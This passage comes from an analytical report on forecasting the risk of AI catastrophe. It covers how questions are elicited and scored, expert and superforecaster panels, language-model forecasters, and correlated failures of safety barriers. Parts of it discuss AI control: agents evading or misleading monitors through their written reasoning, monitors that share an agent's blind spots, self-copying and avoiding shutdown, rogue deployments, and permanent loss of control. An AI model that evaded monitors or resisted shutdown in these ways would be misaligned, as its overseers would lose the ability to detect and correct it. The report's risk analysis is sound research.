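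Selection also affects more careful samples. About 42% of the experts in the 2022 tournament had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. More than half of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have been unusually interested in catastrophes. Selection can also favour people who are less worried, because superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where the safest guess is often that little will change.

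Nearly everyone has trouble with very small probabilities. Morris explains that people usually treat very unlikely events as impossible but give them too much weight when asked about them, as they must be in an elicitation. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) note in *Measuring subjective probabilities* that surveys have traditionally asked for a number between 0 and 100%. On that scale one in a million is 0.0001%, which few people would think of writing. Karger recounts that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as an optimist about AI and put the chance of extinction at perhaps 15%.

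An experiment by Karger's team shows how much the format of a question can change the answers. The team recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked them for the probability of human extinction by 2100. It then asked the same people again, this time giving them a list of eight or ten events of known probability, such as being killed by lightning, and asking for odds instead of percentages.

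| Median answer | Percentages, no list | Odds, with list |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000, although the respondents had received no new information about AI. They may have meant "very unlikely" both times and not known how to write it as a percentage. Another possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one that remained. We therefore cannot assume that either column shows the probabilities people had in mind.

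The second version changed both the list and the format, so we don't know which mattered more. Testing four groups, using percentages or odds, each with and without the list, would separate the two effects. The 2022 experiment also didn't include experts or superforecasters. An employee of the institute expects them to be less affected, which is plausible, but even a thousandth of this effect would change an estimate by a factor of 600.

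Some question formats can partly reduce errors in judging small probabilities. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests frequencies such as "3 in 10,000" for chances below 1%, always with the same denominator, because readers can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger chance than 1 in 500. An analyst can also ask experts whether the risk is higher or lower than that of a familiar event, or ask first for the nearest power of ten. Researchers can test these formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning, and keep the ones that produce the most accurate answers.

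### Rewarding forecasts that nobody can check yet

Forecasting contests usually reward people with a proper scoring rule, under which they do best on average by stating what they really believe. One such rule, the Brier score, gives a penalty of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is 20% and says so expects a penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. If she said 5%, she would expect 0.18, and if she said 50%, she would expect 0.25.

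In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) consider ordinary forecasting tournaments poorly suited to existential risk because nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until then. Reciprocal scoring instead rewards people for predicting another panel's forecasts. The blog post *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that this might work because, if each panel expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one for all of them to settle on.

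In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and others to a proper scoring rule based on real outcomes. The two groups were equally accurate, and both were more accurate than a control group. This is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people work hard and think carefully.

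Scoring forecasters on how closely they match another panel's estimate doesn't expose a mistake that all the panels share, because no one's score suffers for it. If a forecaster has a good argument that the risk is 20% but expects the other panel to say 1%, she will score best by writing 1%, and her argument will be lost. Panels may also settle on a figure for reasons other than accuracy, for instance because everyone has read Toby Ord's 1-in-10 estimate.

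Hadshar notes that people who predict other people's forecasts well also tend to be more accurate on short-range questions, but there is little evidence on whether this holds for long-range ones. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts also gave lower estimates of catastrophic risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run. Reciprocal scoring penalises that mistake, even though the people who make it could still be right about AI.

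Another approach is to forecast earlier events, so that the forecasts can be scored. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) asked experts to build small Bayesian networks of questions whose answers would change their estimates of AI risk. Suppose an expert puts the risk at 5%, but would raise it to 15% if a certain event happened by 2030 and lower it to 2.5% if it didn't. The event is worth forecasting, and forecasts of it can be scored by 2030, but the expert's estimates of how it would affect the risk still can't be.

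### A figure that answered a different question

A prediction about a panel is easily mistaken for a prediction about the world, as happened with the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked experts what percentage of the panel's members would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest to reality. The average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, but the first report presented this as the chance that the world would most closely resemble that scenario. The institute corrected the text after readers complained.

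titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows how much this matters. Take an expert who believes that rapid progress has a probability of 23%. She thinks the panel's most common answer will be "rapid" with a probability of 90% if progress really is rapid, and 20% if it isn't. In a panel of 57, she expects 49 members to choose "rapid" in the first case and 11 in the second.

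| Question | Calculation | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | | 23% |
| How likely is "rapid" to be the most common answer? | 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 | 36% |
| What share of the panel will choose "rapid"? | (0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 11) / 57 | 35% |

The best answer here is 35%, because the penalty was the square of the error. If the penalty had been the size of the error, her best answer would be the more likely of the two values, 19% (11 out of 57). Hardly anyone would work this out during a long survey, and at least one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread the question. The published 23% probably mixes answers to different questions.

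The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the panel's votes because they can be counted even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. It also maintains that the error does not affect the report's main findings. titotal accepts that some questions should be possible to score, but would also ask people directly for their own probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* also objects that people had to choose among three scenarios even if they thought none would fit, so a future with far less progress than the slow scenario would still count as slow.

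The probability that a panel of judges will announce a rare event can be much higher than the probability that the event will happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a permanent loss of control by 2035 a probability of 1%. She expects the panel to recognise a loss of control 90% of the time if it happens, and to announce one 5% of the time if it doesn't. The probability that the panel announces a loss of control is then 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05, or almost 6%, and most of that comes from the judges' mistakes.

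### Three ways to combine the same estimates

Suppose the elicitation has gone well, and three experts give a permanent loss of control probabilities of 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The analyst can combine them in at least three ways:

- *Mean:* (0.1% + 1% + 20%) / 3 = 7%.
- *Median:* the middle value, 1%.
- *Geometric mean of odds:* the odds are 1:999, 1:99 and 1:4. The cube root of 999 × 99 × 4 is about 73.4, so the combined odds are 1:73.4, or 1.3%.

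The mean follows from the ordinary rules of probability if the analyst thinks exactly one of the experts has the right probability and each is equally likely to be the one. It is then the figure to use for calculating expected losses. But the 20% estimate accounts for 95% of the mean. If the analyst gave that expert only a 10% chance of being right and split the rest equally between the other two, the weighted mean would be 2.5%.

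The median protects against a single expert who exaggerates or makes a typing error. If the third expert said 99% instead of 20%, the median would stay at 1%. This is also a weakness, since the third expert might have an excellent reason for saying 99%. In a small group, the median also depends heavily on who was invited. Adding a fourth expert who also said 20% would raise it to 10.5%.

The geometric mean of odds treats a change from 0.1% to 1% as about as important as one from 1% to 10%, which suits experts who disagree by orders of magnitude. When the experts agree on how strong new evidence is, it also gives the same result whether Bayes' rule is applied before or after their estimates are combined. If all three experts see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5, the result is 6.4% either way. With the ordinary mean, the result is 20% if the experts update first and 27% if the analyst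 combines their estimates first.

However, the geometric mean is very sensitive to extremely low answers, as in Froolow's survey. If the first expert had said one in a million instead of 0.1%, the result would fall from 1.3% to 0.14%, while the ordinary mean would stay at about 7%. An answer of exactly zero would make the result zero, whatever the others said. This is a serious drawback because people have so much trouble expressing small probabilities.

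All three rules give a figure between the lowest and highest estimates, and sometimes the right answer lies outside that range. Suppose three experts start from a prior of 10%, and each privately sees a different, independent piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Each arrives at 25%, so all three rules also give 25%. Somebody who knew all three pieces of evidence would multiply the prior odds of 1:9 by 27 and arrive at 75%. Experts on rogue AI mostly read the same papers and incident reports, so three of them who agree on 25% usually provide much less evidence than three experts with independent evidence would.

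## What expert panels say about AI catastrophe, and how far to trust them

Since 2022, several panels have estimated the probability of AI catastrophe this century, with medians ranging from about 0.1% to 20%. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, and some comes from asking different people about different events.

### The 2022 tournament

Hadshar reports that the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. They forecast risks from AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds. According to the online Longterm Wiki, the median expert gave a 3% probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For extinction from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters.

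Measured in percentage points, the two groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the ratios are similar. The experts' figure for AI is about eight times the superforecasters', and a reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that the experts' figure for extinction by nuclear war (0.55%) was also more than seven times the superforecasters' (0.074%). Participants who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons too. Part of the gap on AI therefore probably exists because some people expect more disasters in general, or write down larger numbers for anything unlikely.

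### Scoring the first answers

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checks the forecasts for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
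| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each row favours the experts by a factor of two to four, but multiplying the ratios would count the same surprise, the rapid improvement of language models, four times.

The superforecasters did better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, the experts expected $3.50, and the real price was $7.50. The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule of assuming that nothing changes. That rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen.

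The organisers had hoped to learn whose long-range estimates deserve more trust. They found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on the risks by 2100, and every coefficient was close to zero. With 169 people, a correlation has a margin of error of about 0.15, so a strong relationship is unlikely. A moderate one could still exist, because 38 questions measure skill poorly, which weakens any observed correlation. More answers will come in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

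### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up study with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The 20% and 0.12% estimates used earlier to illustrate the effect of priors came from this study's concerned and sceptical groups. The concerned group were 11 experts suggested mainly by people in the effective altruism movement and at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

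The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio of the concerned group's odds to the sceptics' fell from about 333 to about 208. Many participants did not attribute even this much change to the arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, since each group could summarise the other's case well, although one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the first point on the concerned group's own list, that survival requires many things to go right. The groups also agreed that powerful AI is likely. The sceptics gave a 90% probability, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI will outperform people at the thinking involved in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks therefore matters less here, because faster progress would only bring forward something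 the sceptics already mostly expected.

The concerned participants and the sceptics disagreed about when AI will replace humans as the main force deciding the future. The median concerned participant said 2045, and the median sceptic said 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. They had largely started from different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived.

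The groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned group. That question covered a wider set of outcomes, including a large fall in population or in reported well-being. Still, much of their disagreement about this century seems to be about timing.

One reader took the concerned group's failure to persuade the sceptics as strong evidence against its case, because superforecasters have good records and little to lose by changing their minds. This inference holds only if skill at short-range forecasting carries over to questions about 2100, and the tournament produced no evidence that it does.

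### Questions that could narrow the gap

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that could usually be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for the median pair. METR's finding from early 2026, that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not make them highly robust, seems to fall between a yes and a no.

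It may seem odd that anyone can expect a gap to close, since nobody can expect to change their own estimate on average. The explanation is that each side expects the other to be surprised. Suppose two groups put the risk at 20% and 1%:

| | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the crux event | 50% | 10% |
| Risk if it happens | 30% | 5.5% |
| Risk if it doesn't | 10% | 0.5% |

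The concerned group gives the event a 50% chance, so it expects the sceptics to end up at 3% on average, which would narrow the gap from 19 points to 17. The sceptics give it a 10% chance, so they expect the concerned group to come down to 12%, which would narrow the gap to 11 points. If both groups gave the event the same probability, neither would expect the gap to narrow. If the event happens, the gap grows to 24.5 points.

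The groups also wanted different evidence. The most informative cruxes for the concerned group were mostly about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or real demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. For both groups, one highly informative question was whether their own peers would change their minds. If panellists follow their peers, a panel of 11 contains fewer than 11 independent opinions.

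Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues looked for better forecasting questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, and turned the events the interviewees named into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how the answer to each question would change their probability that AI reduces humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100.

A question is informative if its answer could change the estimate a lot and neither answer is nearly certain. Take again the expert whose 5% would become 15% or 2.5%, depending on whether a certain event happened. These figures imply that the event has a probability of 20%. Before she knows the answer, her expected Brier penalty is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Afterwards it is

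0.2 × 0.15 × 0.85 + 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.975 = 0.045.

The answer removes about 5% of the penalty that a perfect oracle would remove. McCaslin and colleagues also score questions as a percentage of the maximum possible value. Their best question, which scored 6.3%, was whether AI will cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and the response will be ineffectual. The second best, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems somewhere will shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections or housing by 2030. A question about whether developers will have to disable an AI that seeks power, for instance by copying itself or hacking, scored 1.6%. The best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites scored 0.3%.

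Among questions due by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. But even the best question removed less than 10% of the uncertainty, and only eight people rated it. All the experts in the study were very worried about AI and all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so we can't tell whether differences between the groups come from their opinions or their training.

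### The expert panel of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a larger and more recent source, consists of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who make forecasts every month (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The main question was whether AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

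The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI is only a capable assistant by the end of 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The last column shows the medians that don't assume either scenario, which the institute published in September.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
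| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5% |

The institute says rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the factor is more than 12.

The panel considers smaller disasters far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% probability that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the general public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will come by 2035, which implies a probability of roughly 31% for the experts. They most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

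The superforecasters' 70% makes it hard to argue that they don't take AI seriously. The difficult step is from a disaster that kills 50 people to one that kills hundreds of millions, and panel members disagreed about it in their written reasons. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting in time. Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed about the same thing when they estimated Disempowerment.

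The choice of panel also matters. The experts in the 2022 tournament put the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20%. This panel gave 10% on a similar question, although AI had advanced a great deal since the tournament.

### Why the medians do not add up

A single coherent forecaster's overall estimate is the average of her estimates for the scenarios, weighted by how probable she considers each one. As with the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises, a group's medians don't have to obey such a rule, because the median answer to each question may come from a different person. Here are three invented forecasters who are each perfectly coherent and consider only slow and rapid progress possible:

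| Forecaster | Rapid progress | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 0.1% | 5% | 0.59% |
| Second | 50% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Third | 50% | 2% | 20% | 11% |
| Median | 50% | 1% | 5% | 1% |

Combining the medians in the first three columns gives 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%, three times the median overall risk.

The real panel shows something similar. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, the medians for 2030 and 2050 would imply a probability of about 25% for rapid progress, but those for 2100 would imply 38%. Both scenarios describe AI in 2030, so all three years should give the same probability. The panel's third scenario, moderate progress, could account for some of the difference. The panel gave rapid progress 23% in an earlier survey, but that figure can't settle the matter because it was a forecast of the panel's own future votes.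 For an overall figure, it is therefore better to use the one the experts gave directly, or to combine each expert's answers before taking the median.

### Forecasts by language models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which gets its forecasts from language models instead of people. The system, described in the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. The headline figure is the median of their forecasts.

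On 10 September, the median forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because the median was 6%, the other two models' forecasts must lie between 4.5% and 7.5%, so three of the four forecasts are fairly close and Opus 5's is much lower.

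The figures imply a yearly risk of about 0.3% between 2031 and 2050, roughly thirty times the risk for the first 12 months. The yearly risk halves after 2050. The models apparently include a dangerous period in the middle of the century, and a forecaster who wants to challenge the 6% could begin by asking why.

The models also forecast the highest score on the capabilities index six months ahead, with a median of 176. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own forecast, its probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 typically rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take 0.47% to about 0.67%. The institute's white paper adds preliminary forecasts that depend on policy. Neither kind of forecast directly measures the effect of capability or policy on risk. For example, a government might adopt a strict policy because something alarming had happened, so the risk under that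 policy could look high even if the policy reduced it.

The institute trusts these forecasts mainly because an AI model matched superforecasters in July 2026 on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting accuracy. That is an achievement, but it only shows skill at questions that can be scored. Among the people in the tournament, that skill was unrelated to their views on 2100, and nobody has shown that it is a better guide to long-range forecasts when the forecaster is a model.

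The models' estimates also depend partly on the experts' views, because the models learned from human writing that includes Carlsmith's report, published estimates of p(doom) and the arguments for and against them. If a model's 6% only summarises such opinions, it is not new evidence to someone who has already read them.

Nor are the models independent of one another, since two companies built all four and probably trained them on much of the same text. If the errors of n forecasters have the same size and any two have a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of

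n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. With four models and a correlation of 0.8, that is about 1.2.

The models' estimate of 6% by 2050 is three times the 2% from the institute's expert panel, so they did not simply copy it. They may have weighted the same evidence differently. But the experts answered before the Hugging Face break-in and the models after it, and the questions were worded similarly, not identically. Researchers could separate the effect of the news by asking the models again using only information from before June. They could also check whether models and people tend to make the same mistakes on questions with known answers.

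### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed a much larger group four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisation wrote to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake.

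The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Kestin and Soares note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the same question had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in the 2023 survey.

The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but opinion may have changed much less. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a small change in the share who say 10% or more can move the median from one to the other. Across all versions of the question in the new survey, 51% gave at least 10%, so the median only just reached that level. The mean rose by about two percentage points.

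The wording of the questions also matters a great deal. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098, although machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics of the 2023 survey also objected to how it framed the extinction question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

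With a response rate of only 10%, selection could bias the result a lot. If only 30% of non-respondents would have given a figure of 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would be about 32% instead of 51%. The organisation also thinks its sample contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. All the answers predate the incidents of 2026.

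Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a newer, much smaller poll, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. About 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 8% found it not at all plausible. "Very plausible" could mean 10% to one researcher and 70% to another, so these answers can't be turned into a probability.

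### Which figures are about rogue AI

All the headline figures in this section include catastrophes that don't involve a rogue AI. The estimates from the tournament, the argument between the two groups and the conditional trees cover extinction or existential catastrophe from AI by any route. Those from the expert panel and the language models cover mass deaths, which could come from a terrorist using an AI system that follows instructions or from a fault in a military one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Delphi study by Noetel (2026), is broader still and covers 24 kinds of risk.

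A few narrower questions come closer to measuring the risk of rogue AI. The Automated AI Risk Outlook has separate forecasts for harm from misaligned AI and for human disempowerment. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% among the different researchers who answered the general question, even though the general question covers every outcome included in the narrower one. As in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment on the invasion of Poland, the event seemed more probable when it came with an explanation.

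A forecaster needs two more estimates to get from a general figure to the probability of rogue AI. Suppose half of the expert panel's 2% by 2050 consists of cases in which people permanently lose control of an AI system and a tenth of humanity dies as a result. The probability of event C, from the beginning of this report, is then 1%. If 30% of permanent losses of control kill that many people, the probability of a permanent loss, event B, is 0.01 / 0.3, or about 3%. If only 5% do, it is 20%. The panel was not asked about either share, so its 2% is compatible with very different opinions about whether people will keep control.

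## Estimating how much a countermeasure helps

Even a good estimate of the risk doesn't show how much a particular countermeasure would lower it. A government considering a new rule for AI companies would like to know the probability of a permanent loss of control with the rule and without it, but it can only observe what happens under the option it chooses.

### The risk with the measure and without it

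The effect of a countermeasure is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = risk if nobody imposes the measure − risk if somebody does.

The effect of a countermeasure is the difference between the risk with it and the risk without it, where everything up to the decision is the same in both cases. If the risk is 4% without a rule and 3% with it, the rule reduces the risk by one percentage point, or a quarter. It helps to report both the absolute and the relative reduction, since people can agree about one and not the other. If the concerned and sceptical groups, with their estimates of 20% and 0.12%, both thought a rule would halve the risk, the reduction would be 10 percentage points by the concerned group's estimate and 0.06 by the sceptics'.

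In a simulation, an analyst can calculate a countermeasure's effect directly, as Johnston did when he tripled the monitoring in EleutherAI's model and left the other inputs alone. With real companies, comparing developers that have a safeguard with developers that don't can mislead badly, because people take precautions where the danger is greatest. Murray and colleagues note that AI companies' safety frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds, so the most capable systems should have the strictest safeguards.

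Suppose there are 100 developers, and that strict monitoring halves the yearly risk of a serious incident at each of them:

| Type of system | Developers | Of these, monitored | Risk if monitored | Risk if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable | 40 | 36 | 20% | 40% |
| Ordinary | 60 | 6 | 1% | 2% |

Monitoring would halve the average annual risk of an incident, from 17.2% if no developer had it to 8.6% if a regulator imposed it on everyone. Comparing the developers who have it now with those who don't would wrongly suggest that it makes incidents almost four times as likely. The 42 monitored developers can expect 7.3 incidents a year between them, a rate of 17%, while the 58 others can expect 2.7, a rate of 4.6%.

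The analyst can correct this by comparing developers of the same type, provided she knows which differences matter. Differences she hasn't measured can also make a safeguard look more effective than it is. If the companies with the most careful staff adopt it first, the safeguard will seem to produce benefits that come from their carefulness. A regulator could avoid both errors by randomly choosing the order in which companies must comply with a new rule, and counting precursors in the meantime. That would measure the effect on precursors, which isn't quite the effect on catastrophes, but it would be far better than what exists now.

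Conditional forecasts like those in the Automated AI Risk Outlook have the same weakness. The analyst can avoid it by asking forecasters to imagine that a policy comes into force for an unrelated reason.

People may also fail to make full use of a countermeasure that is in place. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes the capacity for oversight from the oversight people carry out, which may be less because of cost or negligence. For example, before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop the activity behind an early alert. The probability that monitoring fails therefore has to include the chance that the people who read the alerts don't act on them.

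### Barriers that fail together

Companies rarely rely on a single barrier. An agent might work in a sandbox, under a monitoring system, with an employee on duty who can shut it down. If each of these fails half the time when it is needed, and they fail independently, all three fail 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time.

Common-cause failure makes this figure too low. The simplest way to include it is the beta-factor model. As PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page for engineers, explains, the model assumes that every component in a group fails when the shared cause occurs. Let q be the probability that one barrier fails on demand, and β (beta) the share of its failures that come from the shared cause. The shared cause then has a probability of βq, and each barrier fails for reasons of its own with a probability of (1 − β)q. For three barriers,

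P(all fail) ≈ βq + ((1 − β)q)³.

With q at 50%, this gives:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Shared cause | Own causes, per barrier | All three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% | 12.5% |
| A fifth | 10% | 40% | 16.4% |
| Half | 25% | 25% | 26.6% |
| All | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The formula is meant for rare failures and slightly understates the answer when failures are this common. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, defines a barrier's own failure rate as the rate at which it fails when the shared cause is absent. Under that definition, the two middle rows are 18% and 28%.

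Adding barriers cannot push the total risk below the probability of the shared cause. If failures were independent, the third barrier would halve the risk, from 25% to 12.5%. If half of all failures have a shared cause, it lowers the risk only from 31% to 27%. The new barrier still works half the time, but mostly when one of the others would have worked too.

The more reliable the barriers are, the more a rare shared cause of failure matters. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 1,000 times, for independent reasons. Both should then fail together once in a million times. A shared cause that disables both once in 10,000 times raises this to about 101 in a million, and a third barrier with the same weakness would hardly reduce it.

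*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an extreme example with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in 10 billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time. If just 1% of each technique's failures had a common cause, all ten would fail together about once in 1,000 times, which is ten million times as often as under independence. The bowtie study treated its barriers as independent, so it probably underestimated the risk.

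### What AI barriers might have in common

Several shared causes seem plausible for AI:

- The same family of models does the work and monitors it, so the monitor may have the same blind spots as the agent.
- Several monitors rely on one source of information, such as an agent's written reasoning. In the Mythos 5 incident, that reasoning would have misled one type of monitor.
- Developers test every barrier on the same staged incidents, and nobody notices a kind of incident that is missing from the set.
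- One decision removes several barriers, as when testers switch off the filters and leave the internet connection open.
- Commercial pressure weakens everything at once. Noetel makes this point about developers and regulators, whom experts consider the most responsible for managing AI risks. Competition punishes a cautious developer, and it also gives developers a reason to press for weaker rules.

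*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) provides some evidence on how much models have in common. It repeated a 1986 experiment in which programmers separately wrote the same piece of software, but with AI agents as the programmers, using a range of models and three programming languages. The 48 versions that passed an entry test then ran on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent.

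Redundancy still helped. On average, a single version failed on 387 inputs, and a majority vote of three versions failed on 131. More than two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed at all. But if the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on fewer than one input in a million on average. Voting therefore reduced failures about threefold, while assuming independence would have predicted a reduction of several hundredfold. Ron and colleagues traced many of the joint failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. Using a different model doesn't remove such causes, because they are part of the task.

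*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a similar result from another experiment, in which a vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. It warns that if similar models write, defend and test software, the others may all miss a flaw that the first one overlooks.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially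 those from its own company.

Buying the monitor from a competitor would help a little, but most of the similarity between the two models would remain. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies in this dataset, and about 7 points more often in a larger one with 349 models. Wrong answers in an exam are a rough proxy for missed misbehaviour, and nobody has a reliable value of β for AI monitoring.

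Dung and Mai judged which of seven conditions could cause each of seven AI safety techniques to fail. Training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and using a weaker model to train a stronger one share five of these conditions, including early deception by the AI system and abilities that become extreme or grow in sudden jumps. AI debate, in which models argue against each other before a judge, and representation engineering, which adjusts a model's internal activity, have less in common. The only condition that clearly threatens both is that good behaviour learned in training may not carry over to new situations. These judgements are exploratory and don't include probabilities, and two techniques with the same weakness won't necessarily fail on the same occasion. Still, the judgements suggest that adding a second technique of a different kind may help more than adding a slightly more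 reliable one of the same kind.

Engineers reduce common-cause failure by giving barriers different sensors, technologies and power supplies. For AI, a physically disconnected network is useful alongside a monitoring model because it doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

### Why a measured failure rate may not carry over

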